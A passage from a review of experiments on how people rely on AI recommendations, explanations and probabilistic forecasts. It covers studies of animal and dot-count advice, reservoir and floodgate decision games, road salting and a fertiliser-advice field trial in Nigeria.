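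Incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). If an explanation wrongly describes an animal's throat as white, an expert can see the error and ignore it, while a beginner may conclude that the identification is wrong or look for the wrong feature in the next photograph.

The same summary describes a follow-up in which participants identified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people and AI together less accurate, and left participants worse at the task when they later worked alone. A study that compared only single decisions would miss this later effect. For example, a patrol commander might learn from a series of charts that poachers avoid steep ground, when the pattern exists only because rangers rarely climb there. She may keep applying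 it after she no longer has the software.

### Leopards, jaguars and wrong advice

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested how easily wrong advice overcomes a person's own judgement. They put 32 questions to each of 175 adults recruited through email lists, Reddit and Facebook. Half of the questions asked which of two similar animals a photograph showed, such as a leopard or a jaguar. The rest asked which of two photographs contained the larger crowd. The advice came from real neural networks. These were right on 72 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the type of question, but the researchers selected questions so that half of the advice was wrong.

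| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a recommendation | 58.7% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was right | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was wrong | 21.9% | 35.4% |
| Average accuracy with recommendations, half of them wrong | 56.3% | 62.9% |
| The same average if 80 per cent were right | 76.9% | 79.4% |

The last two rows are calculations from the rows above them. People judged crowds correctly about 72 per cent of the time without advice, but only about 35 per cent of the time after a wrong recommendation. Because half the recommendations were wrong, the advice lowered their overall accuracy by 9 percentage points. If they had reacted the same way to a model that was right 80 per cent of the time, its advice would have raised their accuracy by 7 to 8 points. They would still have done slightly worse than someone who always followed the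 model, because they were only 3.7 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. Under the condition in the previous section, doing better than the model would require a ratio above 4.

For some questions, participants also had short videos about the network's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar images and its output for the images shown. The videos did not point out features of the animal. Participants who had to watch all of them agreed with the recommendations more often than with the recommendation alone, by 3.7 points for animals and 8 points for crowds. Only the difference for crowds was statistically significant. The videos did not improve accuracy when the recommendation was wrong.

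The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that all four types of information increased trust. This claim rests partly on a comparison of participants who had watched a given video with those who had not. In one version of the experiment, participants could choose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more inclined to follow the network. The randomized comparison is more reliable, and it shows a clear increase in only one of the two tasks.

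Sometimes the network was almost guessing and gave low, nearly equal probabilities for both animals. Participants rejected 28.4 per cent of wrong recommendations of this kind, compared with 15.4 per cent of wrong recommendations that looked normal. Only the videos about the network's output showed the probabilities, so people who had not seen one may have reacted to something odd in the photograph. In the animal task, people with higher scores in mathematics and logic rejected the dubious recommendations more often if they had watched these videos, while people with lower scores rejected them less often if they had watched. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but they suggest that people who can't interpret a display meant as a warning may trust the recommendation more because of it.

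### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, set up a case in which the explanation did expose the fault. In an online experiment, 1,565 US workers had a minute to estimate how many dots were in each of 16 images. The images contained between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count. For each image, the workers made a first estimate, received an algorithm's advice and made a final estimate.

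The algorithm was a simple sampling rule, not machine learning. It counted the dots in three small patches and scaled the count up to the whole image. It sampled only near the edges, and the dots were denser in the middle, so its advice was far too low. The explanation consisted of the three patches drawn on the image and a description of the calculation, with no warning that the result was biased.

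The researchers randomly assigned 1,263 of the participants to one of four groups: advice alone, advice with the explanation, advice with feedback (the true number after each round), or advice with both.

| Group | Following the advice, compared with advice alone | Accuracy, compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lower | No better, possibly worse |
| Feedback | Lower | Better |
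| Explanation and feedback | Lowest of all | No significant difference |

People who saw the explanation moved away from bad advice, but their estimates did not improve, and in the main analysis they became worse. Some of this harm came from absurd answers, such as zero, which were more common in the groups with explanations. When Biermann and colleagues removed every final estimate below 100, about 6 per cent of the total, the harm shrank but did not disappear. They therefore conclude only that the explanation did not help.

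They suggest that participants noticed the bias but had no better estimate of their own. The advice was poor, but in 13 of the 16 rounds it was closer to the truth than the average first estimate of the people who saw the explanation. Participants could have used the advice as a minimum and added to it, but the researchers found no sign that they did. Similarly, a reservoir operator who learned that a forecast had extrapolated from snow gauges in the valleys would know that it was probably too low, but she could not say by how much unless she also knew how much snow lay higher up.

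Feedback gave participants that missing information. Once they knew that the last image had contained 2,000 dots, they could judge whether the next looked fuller or emptier. Their first estimates became more accurate than the algorithm's in 14 of 16 rounds. Participants therefore improved by learning the task as well as the algorithm's weakness, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

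The remaining 302 participants received both explanation and feedback, but half of their images had evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm was accurate. They followed the advice more closely in those rounds, distinguishing situations where the algorithm worked from those where it failed. Earlier research on algorithm aversion had found instead that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. No group saw the mixture of images with only an explanation or only feedback, so it is unclear which of the two enabled participants to make the distinction.

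### Important inputs and the weight of advice

The charts in natural-resource tools usually show which inputs counted most. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tested charts of this kind on 1,511 people in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They ran two experiments with the same design but different recruitment sites. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages, their ratings of each other and the similarity of their interests. They estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then revise their estimate. The model classified about 79 per cent of new couples correctly, better than people did on average.

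Some participants saw a global SHAP chart, others saw a local chart for each couple, and a third group saw no chart. The local charts were made with LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simpler one. Half of each group also learned after every answer whether the couple had gone on a second date.

The researchers measured reliance with the weight of advice and accuracy with the distance between the final estimate and the outcome. The effects below are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, given in standard deviations, which express a difference relative to how much people's results vary.

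| | Reliance, experiment 1 | Reliance, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global chart | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Local chart | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The charts' only statistically significant effect was an increase in reliance from the global chart in the first experiment, and this result did not hold when the researchers calculated the weight of advice in other ways. Neither chart had a detectable effect on accuracy. The confidence intervals rule out a reduction in error of more than about 0.17 standard deviations, so any benefit in this task is at most small.

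None of the participants reported difficulty understanding the system. But a chart showing that the model gave most weight to attractiveness did not let them check whether a particular couple would meet again.

Feedback increased reliance here and reduced it in the dot experiment. These results are compatible because the dating model was better than its users and the dot algorithm was biased, so in both cases people moved towards the amount of reliance that the advice justified. However, feedback also made them more erratic. The share of answers that went past the advice rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. Ahn and colleagues found that participants who had followed the model and done worse than their own first estimate trusted it less with later couples, and often went against it. This was a poor reason to distrust the model,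 because the outcomes depended partly on chance.

### Earlier null results and the pooled evidence

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared people who made decisions alone, with AI predictions, or with both predictions and explanations. Predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. Participants had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that ability. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of participants' accuracy.

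*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reported a randomised trial with image explanations of different quality. Neither accurate nor faulty explanations significantly affected people's accuracy, their trust in the predictions or their understanding of the model, even though a faulty explanation should have been a warning sign.

Simple models, such as short decision trees and small policies, don't necessarily solve the problem. Suresh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who could see a model's variables and weights were less able to correct an inaccurate prediction than people who could not. The extra detail may have distracted them from the unusual features of the case.

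Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their meta-analysis gave more weight to the more precise results. People with AI did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks tended to show gains.

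People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it. The size of the gain or loss did not differ significantly between experiments with and without AI explanations. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks and models.

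In pooled comparisons within experiments, people given explained advice do better on average than people given no advice, but only slightly better than people given the same advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit of an explainable system therefore comes from its predictions. Experiments with a higher risk of bias tend to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be smaller. The type of explanation alone does not account for the differences between studies.

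Newer software can make explanations easier to read. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanatory charts with and without a written commentary from a language model. Participants rated their understanding and trust higher when they had the commentary, and the higher understanding statistically accounted for part of the higher trust. These ratings measure perceptions, so they do not show whether the commentary improved decisions. The dot experiment shows that people can even act on an explanation without becoming more accurate.

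### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how often the advice is wrong, which the experimenter usually decides. Suppose an explanation makes people follow every kind of recommendation more often by the same amount, *x* percentage points. For yes-or-no decisions, they gain *ax* correct answers from right advice and lose (1 − *a*)*x* to wrong advice, where *a* is the share of advice that is right. Their accuracy changes by

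$$(2a - 1)\,x.$$

If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the experiment on animals and crowds, the change is zero for any *x*. With a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, an 8-point rise in agreement, as with the crowd videos, would raise accuracy by 4.8 points. An explanation that makes people more sceptical of all advice would leave accuracy unchanged when half the advice is wrong, but would lower it if managers were using a good model. A developer who wants to apply an experiment's result to a working tool therefore needs to know how often the advice is wrong in each, and whether the explanation changed people's responses to right and wrong advice by different amounts.

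Tasks also differ in whether people can use an explanation to spot an error. The mushroom pickers benefited from explanations that let them compare photographs. People predicting second dates had nothing to check the chart against, because the outcome was still unknown. Identifying an animal from a camera-trap photograph resembles the mushroom task. Predicting where rangers will find snares, how much snowmelt will reach a reservoir or whether a fire will cross a ridge is more like predicting a second date. The encouraging results from Linz should therefore apply more readily to species identification than to forecasts.

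Experiments with two possible answers probably overstate how much a manager gains from realising that a recommendation is wrong. In those experiments, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, whereas a manager setting a release volume or a fertiliser rate must still choose among many values, as in a dot-estimation task.

The evidence on expertise is less consistent. Knowledge of mushrooms made no difference in Linz, while bird experts resisted incorrect explanations better than beginners did. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Yin in which none of four explanation formats helped people trust a model appropriately in a field they knew little about, and two helped a little in a more familiar field. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people example-based explanations for a model that read handwritten digits. Some saw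 familiar numerals and others saw numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script they did not know. Familiarity changed how quickly people responded to right and wrong classifications, and how correct and helpful they judged them to be.

Expertise probably helps when a person needs it to check the explanation. Somebody who cannot read Kannada numerals cannot tell whether an example is a good match, and a beginner may not know whether a bird has the feature that an explanation describes. But a photograph of a known mushroom provides some of the knowledge that a beginner lacks. Tests of mushroom or AI knowledge do not measure local knowledge, such as which road has flooded.

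### What volunteers can show about managers

A large advantage of experiments with volunteers is their size. Researchers need about 400 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if each person makes one decision. Srepok's 72 rangers would be too few for even one group. Researchers need fewer people if each makes several decisions, but few agencies employ enough commanders or reservoir operators to detect the small effects that the pooled results suggest. An agency that tested an explanation on 20 operators and found no difference would have learned little about whether the explanation had a modest benefit.

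Experiments with volunteers can also show that a problem does not depend on special circumstances. People followed wrong advice about animals even though they had never used the system before and no employer held them accountable. Professional training does not reliably protect people from following wrong advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on hiring decisions with 1,403 students and human-resources employees, in which explanations did not offset the harm from incorrect advice. Suresh and colleagues also cite research in which more detailed explanations led physicians to trust a clinical system more, even when its suggestions were wrong.

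But the volunteers had little local knowledge. In the dating experiment, participants knew none of the couples personally and received facts about each one, followed by a prediction from a model trained on the same kinds of facts. These experiments therefore barely test whether explanations help people combine a prediction with their own knowledge. Researchers could test this by giving each volunteer a true fact that the model lacks and varying whether the explanation shows that the fact matters.

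The stakes were also small. In the dot experiment, participants earned 10 cents less for an estimate that was wrong by 500 dots than for a perfect one. In the experiment on animals and crowds, people received no money for correct answers. Participants in the Linz experiment did not have to eat the stew, so their mistakes carried no physical risk. Real consequences might make managers examine an explanation more carefully, or might make them more likely to follow the official recommendation because it is easier to defend after a bad outcome. Laboratory results do not show which effect would be stronger.

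Outcome feedback was more useful than explanations in both experiments that compared them, but managers often get it late, incompletely or not at all. In the dot experiment, participants made 16 pairs of estimates in an average of 14 minutes, and those given feedback learned the answer each time, whereas a reservoir operator sees one spring melt a year. A patrol commander never learns whether there were snares in the block she skipped, and a fire crew that builds a distant line may never learn whether a nearer one would have held. An agency could provide some feedback by showing staff past forecasts and asking for a decision on each before revealing what happened.

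## Decision games with uncertain forecasts

In a decision game, players act as managers for several rounds. In each round they see a forecast, choose an action and then learn what the river or the weather did. A reservoir operator can play through several spring melts in an afternoon. Researchers have used these games mainly to study uncertainty displays rather than explanations.

### One month at the reservoir

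In *An experiment on risk-based decision-making in water management using monthly probabilistic forecasts*, Crochemore, Ramos and colleagues (2016) asked players to set a reservoir's monthly releases, with target volumes to aim for and limits on how much they could release. In an invented example of one round, the reservoir can hold 100 units of water and now holds 70.

1. The player sees a forecast for the coming months. April's inflow has an even chance of exceeding 20 units and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 35. For May, the figures are 40 and 65.
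2. She may release between 10 and 40 units a month. She chooses 20 for April, which matches the median inflow.
3. The game leader reveals that 30 units flowed in.
4. The reservoir now holds 70 + 30 − 20 = 80 units. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but if 65 units arrive in May, even the largest permitted release will leave 105 units in a reservoir built for 100.

If she had released 30 units in April, she could have got through the same May with 95. Releases are limited, so players have to make room before they know whether they will need it. The forecast for later months therefore matters as well as next month's. The winning players emptied the reservoir gradually in the months before the peak inflow.

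Scientists and operational managers played the game at conferences and meetings, and the researchers collected 162 game sheets from eight sessions. One player in five finished without overfilling the reservoir or breaking the release limits. Every player saw the probabilities, so the game cannot show whether the probabilities helped. That would require a comparison group that saw only the most likely inflows. The high failure rate does not prove that players misread the forecasts, since a sensible plan can still fail when an unlikely inflow occurs.

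### Waiting for the water to arrive

Werner, Averyt and Owen (2013), in *River Forecast Application for Water Management*, ran a similar exercise at three workshops in 2011 and examined the players' plans more closely. Sixty people attended and 51 completed the exercise. The first workshop was a short course at a meeting of the American Meteorological Society, and the second was for water managers in Utah. The third was a National Weather Service training course, where most of the players were forecasters and worked in pairs.

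The imaginary reservoir could hold 500 thousand acre-feet and had room for another 40 thousand on 1 March. (A thousand acre-feet is about 1.2 million cubic metres.) Players could release between 15 and 60 thousand acre-feet a month until the end of July, and had to finish with the reservoir as full as possible without overtopping it. They saw the range of likely inflows for each month and wrote a release plan for the whole season. They then learned the actual inflow for March, received a new forecast and revised the plan, and did the same for each later month. The forecasts and inflows were slightly simplified from those of Lake Granby in Colorado. Thirty-five players were given the inflows of 2010, when high inflows arrived late, and 16 were given those of 2007, when the spring was dry.

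In the wet year, only 5 of the 35 players avoided overtopping. The season's total inflow was not extraordinary. It was 62 thousand acre-feet above the median forecast, but 125 thousand below the volume that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The problem was June, when about 120 thousand acre-feet flowed in, at the very top of the forecast range, and players could release no more than 60 thousand. Fourteen players released enough water over the season, but nine of them released it too late.

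Werner and colleagues call this a "wait and see" approach. Players did revise their plans, but the forecasts changed little during the exercise, so the players were probably responding to inflows they had already seen. Once the May inflows had shown that the year was wet, they could not empty the reservoir fast enough.

Most players had taken the forecast into account. In the wet year, all but three of the first plans called for releasing at least enough water for the median forecast, and some allowed for a little more. Werner and colleagues describe players who planned for an inflow that the river had a 40 per cent chance of exceeding, and so accepted at least a 40 per cent chance of failure. These players knew they should hedge, but made little use of the upper tail of the forecast.

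The dry year fits this account less well. Many of the first plans were close to the historical median, which was far below the median forecast, and most would have led to overtopping if the median forecast had come true. No one's reservoir overtopped, because the inflow was low. Players who had managed reservoirs drew the water down early, while the others held the level steady. With only 16 players, this is weak evidence that experience makes people plan ahead.

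The prize may also have encouraged gambling. It went to whoever finished with the fullest reservoir without overtopping, so overtopping was no worse for a player than finishing with a half-empty reservoir. For a real operator, flooding a town is much worse than finishing the season slightly short of water. On the other hand, the players had chosen to attend a workshop on forecasts and had instructions to use them, so Werner and colleagues expect real managers to use forecasts less. They do not claim that their results are statistically significant or apply to all water managers.

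### What planning for the median costs

Suppose an operator must decide how much space to clear before the spring melt, and the forecast gives five equally likely inflows: 60, 80, 100, 130 and 200 units. Each unit of space that stays empty counts as a loss of 1 because that water is no longer available for irrigation. The table shows the average result when each unit of overflow also counts as a loss of 1, and when it counts as a loss of 9 because it floods houses.

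| Space cleared | Average space left empty | Average overflow | Average cost if overflow costs 1 | Average cost if overflow costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the median) | 12 | 26 | 38 | 246 |
| 130 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 156 |
| 200 | 86 | 0 | 86 | 86 |

The median is the best choice if floods and shortages are equally harmful. But if a unit of flooding does nine times as much harm as a unit of shortage, planning for the median results in almost three times as much harm as clearing space for the largest inflow. An operator who clears 200 units of space will have water to spare in only one year in five, and in the other four she will have to explain why she released so much water.

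The general rule is a relative of the cost-loss threshold. If a unit of overflow does *k* times as much harm as a unit of empty space, she should keep clearing space as long as the chance of needing the next unit is greater than

$$\frac{1}{1 + k}.$$

With *k* = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. The largest inflow has a 20 per cent chance, so she should plan for it. By the same rule, the players who planned for an inflow with a 40 per cent chance of being exceeded acted as if a unit of flooding were only 1.5 times as harmful as a unit of shortage.

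### The same forecast with and without a probability

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) compares decisions made with and without an uncertainty display. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three road-salting experiments with students at the University of Washington.

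The students kept a town's roads free of ice for 120 imaginary winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 17 per cent. They received a small cash payment that depended on their results. In the first experiment, all of them saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else, and another also received an imaginary computer system's recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17 per cent rule. A third group also saw the probability of frost, and a fourth saw that probability as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this".

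LeClerc scored each decision by its average cost given the chance of frost, so a lucky gamble earned no credit. The table shows the results for the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The last two columns cover nights when the chance of frost was close to 17 per cent.

| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best policy | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Salted when they should not have | Did not salt when they should have |
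|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With a recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With a probability | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Both uncertainty displays improved decisions and raised trust compared with the temperature alone. They also reduced the effect of poor forecasts. When LeClerc doubled the forecast error, the average loss rose from $91 to $355 for students who saw the probability, and from $140 to $521 for those who saw only the temperature. A forecast of 35°F looks less wrong after a frosty night if it came with a 20 per cent chance of frost.

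The other 134 students saw the inaccurate forecasts first, and neither display had a significant effect on their decisions or trust. They still distrusted the forecasts after they improved, giving the accurate ones an average rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who had seen the accurate forecasts first. If an agency introduces a new forecast in a year when it proves inaccurate, adding probabilities may therefore do little to gain managers' trust.

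The display also helped least with the kind of decision that matters most in flood control, where even a fairly small chance of harm justifies action. When the chance of frost was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw a probability or frequency salted less often than the others. Their advantage came from salting less on nights when it was unnecessary and more when frost was more likely. Those who reported using a probability threshold put it at about 31 per cent on average, and almost nobody mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Like the reservoir players, the students used the forecast but gave too little weight to an unlikely loss.

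### Explaining the recommendation

A student who followed the computer's recommendation every night would have had the best possible average result. But the students who received the recommendation did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature, a clear case of under-reliance.

LeClerc's second experiment, with 164 students, tested whether explanations would help. One group received the recommendation alone, and another received it with the arithmetic behind the 17 per cent rule. A third group read a plain account of why following the advice would give better results in the long run, even if salting often proved unnecessary, and a control group received no advice. Neither explanation improved decisions or increased trust compared with the recommendation alone. Advice reduced mistakes on nights close to the threshold from 41 per cent to about 35 per cent, but including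 the arithmetic made almost no difference to this reduction.

LeClerc suggests that people prefer to apply their own tolerance for risk. Fok and Weld's argument about checking offers another reason. Students could see from the arithmetic which rule the system followed, but they did not see the night's probability of frost, so they could not apply the rule themselves.

In the third experiment, 170 students received either the temperature alone or the recommendation with a probability or frequency. Students given the combined forecasts saved about $70 to $90 a night. LeClerc recommends combining the two, but no group in this experiment saw the probability without the advice, so the saving may have come entirely from the probability. Students given both still failed to salt on more than half of the nights when the chance of frost was just high enough to justify it.

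### Hydrologists at the floodgate

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) reports a decision game played by 98 people at a geosciences conference in 2012. Most were researchers or professionals in hydrological forecasting and related fields, who might be expected to handle probabilities better than students. They had to decide six times whether to open a gate that would protect a town by flooding farmland. Opening it cost 2,000 tokens, while leaving it closed cost 7,000 if the river rose above 3.9 metres. They then played a second game with the same six forecasts in a different order, mostly shown without their uncertainty.

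Of the 98 players, 72 lost more money in the second game, 14 lost less and 12 lost the same. Four forecasts appeared twice, once with full uncertainty information and once with none, and comparing them shows what changed.

| Forecast river level | Chance of a flood | Opened the gate with uncertainty shown | Opened the gate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
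| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 45% | 10% |

When players saw the probability, more of them opened the gate as the chance of a flood rose. Without it, they relied on how close the forecast was to 3.9 metres. This was exactly the wrong guide in these four cases, because the higher forecasts were also more certain.

Ramos and colleagues judged decisions by whether a flood followed, and by that standard the majority chose correctly in four of the six rounds with uncertainty. If the standard is average cost, the majority chose correctly in all six, because their choices matched the rule of opening the gate only when the chance of a flood is above 2,000/7,000, or about 29 per cent. One of those choices still led to a flood, which had a forecast chance of 20 per cent.

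The comparison has a serious weakness, because every player saw the uncertainty in the first game but not in the second. The second game also opened with a flood in which 86 of the players lost 7,000 tokens, which may have made them more cautious in the next round. This caution could explain part of the jump from 6 to 83 per cent, but not why most players left the gate closed again when the forecast fell to 3.52 metres. None of these games randomly assigned working managers to receive forecasts with or without uncertainty, which would be the most useful test.

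### Simulated floods on the Murrumbidgee

In Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, managers sometimes release water from a dam to flood wetlands downstream, a practice called environmental watering. They can save water by timing the release to join a natural rise in a tributary, but if the tributary carries more water than they expected, the combined flow may flood farmland along the river.

In *Risk mitigation and human judgment in environmental watering under forecast uncertainty*, Ng and Robertson (2025) simulated thousands of watering operations in the Murrumbidgee catchment, with and without measures to limit the risk. They combined an optimisation program with ensemble forecasts, which give many possible future flows instead of one. They paid particular attention to 2010, when the river reached some of the highest flows on record.

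Despite its title, the study was a computer simulation with no human participants. Ng and Robertson discuss how operators could weigh a forecast against other facts during an extreme flow, and they recommend combining that judgement with measures to limit risk. The recommendation is sensible, but the simulation cannot establish whether operators' judgement would reduce the damage or add to it. Researchers could find out by giving operators a sample of the simulated events and comparing their releases with the program's.

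### From the game to the control room

Most of the forecasts in these games did not come from machine learning. The Lake Granby forecasts came from conventional river forecasting, and LeClerc generated his nights from weather records and a simple statistical distribution. The results still matter for machine learning because a player who sees a 20 per cent chance of flooding faces the same choice whichever kind of model produced the figure. They would apply less well if a machine-learning model's probabilities were unreliable in years unlike its training data, or if managers distrusted the model because it used machine learning. A game could test for this distrust by changing only the label on the forecast.

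Games are a good way to test whether people can turn a probability into an action when nothing else prevents them. The floodgate players mostly could, but most of the reservoir players failed at a harder task, which required combining several months of uncertain inflow with a limit on releases. Werner and colleagues think software should do part of that work. The utility Denver Water already runs each possible inflow through a spreadsheet model to see which ones would cross a critical level, so its operators do not have to work this out in their heads.

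Liability is harder to reproduce in a game played with tokens. An operator who releases water for a flood that never comes has visibly wasted it, while one who waits can justify the decision with the inflow she measured at the time. In interviews cited by Werner and colleagues, US water agencies valued reliable delivery and water quality above everything else, and resisted new methods that added any risk of failure, even if they might save money. In surveys in Pennsylvania and South Carolina, managers' willingness to use forecasts depended on how much at risk they felt, not on how accurate they thought the forecasts were.

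Many operators also have to follow rules, some of which let them respond only to water already on the ground or in the river. The players who waited may have been following a professional habit, so we cannot tell from the game whether they failed to understand the forecast. The guidelines for Lakes Powell and Mead on the Colorado River tie decisions to the median forecast, even if an operator understands the upper tail well. Records of actual releases, such as those from California's reservoirs, can therefore provide evidence missing from a game about how operators act under real rules.

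Operators who use forecasts routinely could make better or worse decisions than people playing a game. Robertson, Ng and colleagues, in *Understanding residual risks of forecast-informed river system operations*, describe the use of ensemble forecasts in river operations as in its infancy. Bishop, Milne and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal forecasts for Hume and Dartmouth Reservoir inflows*, list work that remains before operators on the Murray can use such forecasts in their decisions. A game that people play once therefore measures how beginners use probabilities. After several seasons, operators might learn to use the tails of a forecast, or they might stop preparing for unlikely floods because so many never happened.

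## Randomised field trials with farmers

In field trials, farmers' decisions affect their income, whereas players who misjudge a season in a game lose only tokens. Researchers have randomly chosen which villages receive which message, then recorded what farmers bought, planted and harvested. These trials are better evidence of behaviour than surveys of stated preferences, such as the surveys of German farmers. However, most of the advice in the completed trials came from older kinds of model, not machine learning.

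### Fertiliser advice in northern Nigeria

Maize growers in northern Nigeria harvest about 2 tonnes per hectare, less than half of what their land could yield, and more than nine in ten apply less fertiliser than agronomists recommend. In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether better advice would change this. They selected eight households in each of 99 villages, 792 in total, and randomly assigned 33 villages to each of three groups. The advice was for the maize plot each household considered most important. Interviewers surveyed the households at harvest in 2016, before the advice began, and again in 2017 and 2018.

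Every household in a village received the same kind of message. This clustered design makes it less likely that farmers will hear another group's message from a neighbour, but it also makes the results less precise, because neighbours share soil, weather and markets. If a group has *n* households, with *m* in each village and a correlation of *ρ* between the results of neighbours, it provides about as much information as

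$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated households. The researchers planned for a correlation of 0.05, at which the 264 households in each group are worth about 196.

Government farm advisers used a tool called Nutrient Expert on a tablet or phone. They entered the plot's past yields and fertiliser use, the colour and texture of its soil, recent droughts and floods, and local prices. A crop model calibrated on field trials in the region then estimated how the maize would respond to nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. From this, the tool calculated an economically optimal rate and the cheapest combination of local fertilisers that would supply it. This is an agronomic model, not machine learning. The three groups received different information:

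- The control group received the region's general recommendation of 120 kg of nitrogen, 60 kg of phosphate and 60 kg of potash per hectare, with nothing about returns.
- The advice group received a rate for their own plot, instructions on when and where to apply the fertiliser, the reasons for the recommendation, and the profit they could expect at the current maize price.
- The price-range group received all of this, plus a low, a middle and a high maize price with the expected return at each. The prices were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the months after harvest over the previous eight or nine years. In 2018 they were 7,799, 9,360 and 12,980 naira per 100 kg bag.

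The second message was therefore a simple uncertainty display. It covered only prices, because the tool could not accept the rainfall records needed to show how much harvests vary with the weather.

The table shows each group's change compared with the control group, per hectare, with standard errors in brackets. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

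| | Advice, 2017 | Advice and price range, 2017 | Advice, 2018 | Advice and price range, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrients applied (kg) | −3.7 (8.0) | +6.8 (8.4) | +3.4 (6.4) | +15.4 (6.3) |
| Maize yield (kg) | +106 (83) | +245 (82) | +189 (74) | +371 (74) |
| Net revenue (naira) | +6,212 (8,185) | +14,776 (7,937) | +7,454 (5,580) | +20,827 (5,166) |

The advice alone had no clear effect on the amount of fertiliser farmers used. The tool recommended an average of 242 kg of nutrients per hectare to the advice group in 2017, while the general recommendation adds up to 240 kg. Even if every farmer in both groups had followed their recommendation exactly, average use would have been almost the same.

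The advice did change how farmers applied the fertiliser. In 2018 it raised the share of farmers who applied some at sowing by 17 percentage points and the share who placed it in spots, which reduces losses, by 14 points. Better timing and placement probably explain much of the advice group's extra 189 kg of maize.

### What the price range added

Both treatment groups received the tailored advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the price information. In 2018, the price-range group applied 12 kg more nutrients per hectare than the advice group, harvested 182 kg more maize and earned 13,373 naira (about $44) more. The differences in yield and revenue were statistically significant, as was a 9 kg difference in nitrogen, but the difference in total nutrients was not (*p* = 0.07). In 2017, all of these differences were in the same direction, but none was significant.

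The extra nitrogen could plausibly account for the extra maize. The gain was about 20 kg of maize per extra kilogram of nitrogen, within the range of 8 to 25 kg that surveys in Nigeria and elsewhere in Africa have found. The price-range group was also more likely to place the fertiliser in spots, so the amount of nitrogen may not explain the whole gain.

Information about uncertainty can encourage farmers to invest if it shows that even a low price would cover their costs. Suppose a farmer could grow three more bags of maize by spending 20,000 naira on fertiliser. (The yield and cost are invented, but the prices are those of 2018.) If she fears that a bag will sell for only 6,000 naira, she expects to lose 2,000 and does not buy. From the price range, she learns that even at the low price, three bags would bring in 23,397 naira and leave a small profit. If the fertiliser cost 25,000 naira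 instead, she would lose about 1,600 at the same low price, and the display might put her off. As with the fruit grower's frost forecast, the display changes her decision only if it changes whether she expects to gain by acting, and it can do so in either direction.

Oyinbo and colleagues could not determine which of the three prices mattered most, though they suspect the lowest. Some of the effect may also have come from a better central estimate, rather than from seeing the spread. The advice group saw a return based on the market price before planting, while the price-range group also saw a middle price based on years of post-harvest sales, which is a better guide to what farmers would receive. Including a group that received only the middle price would have separated the effect of the better estimate from that of the spread.

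VoxDev's *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria* (2022), the researchers' own summary, suggests that showing how much returns vary may make advice more credible and build trust. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the reported outcomes are farming practices, fertiliser, yields and revenue, not trust. The price range could also have changed farmers' decisions without changing how much they trusted the adviser.

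The trial also cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because both treatment groups heard the reasons for the recommendation, and the control group received a different recommendation without reasons.

### Why the researchers call the effects small

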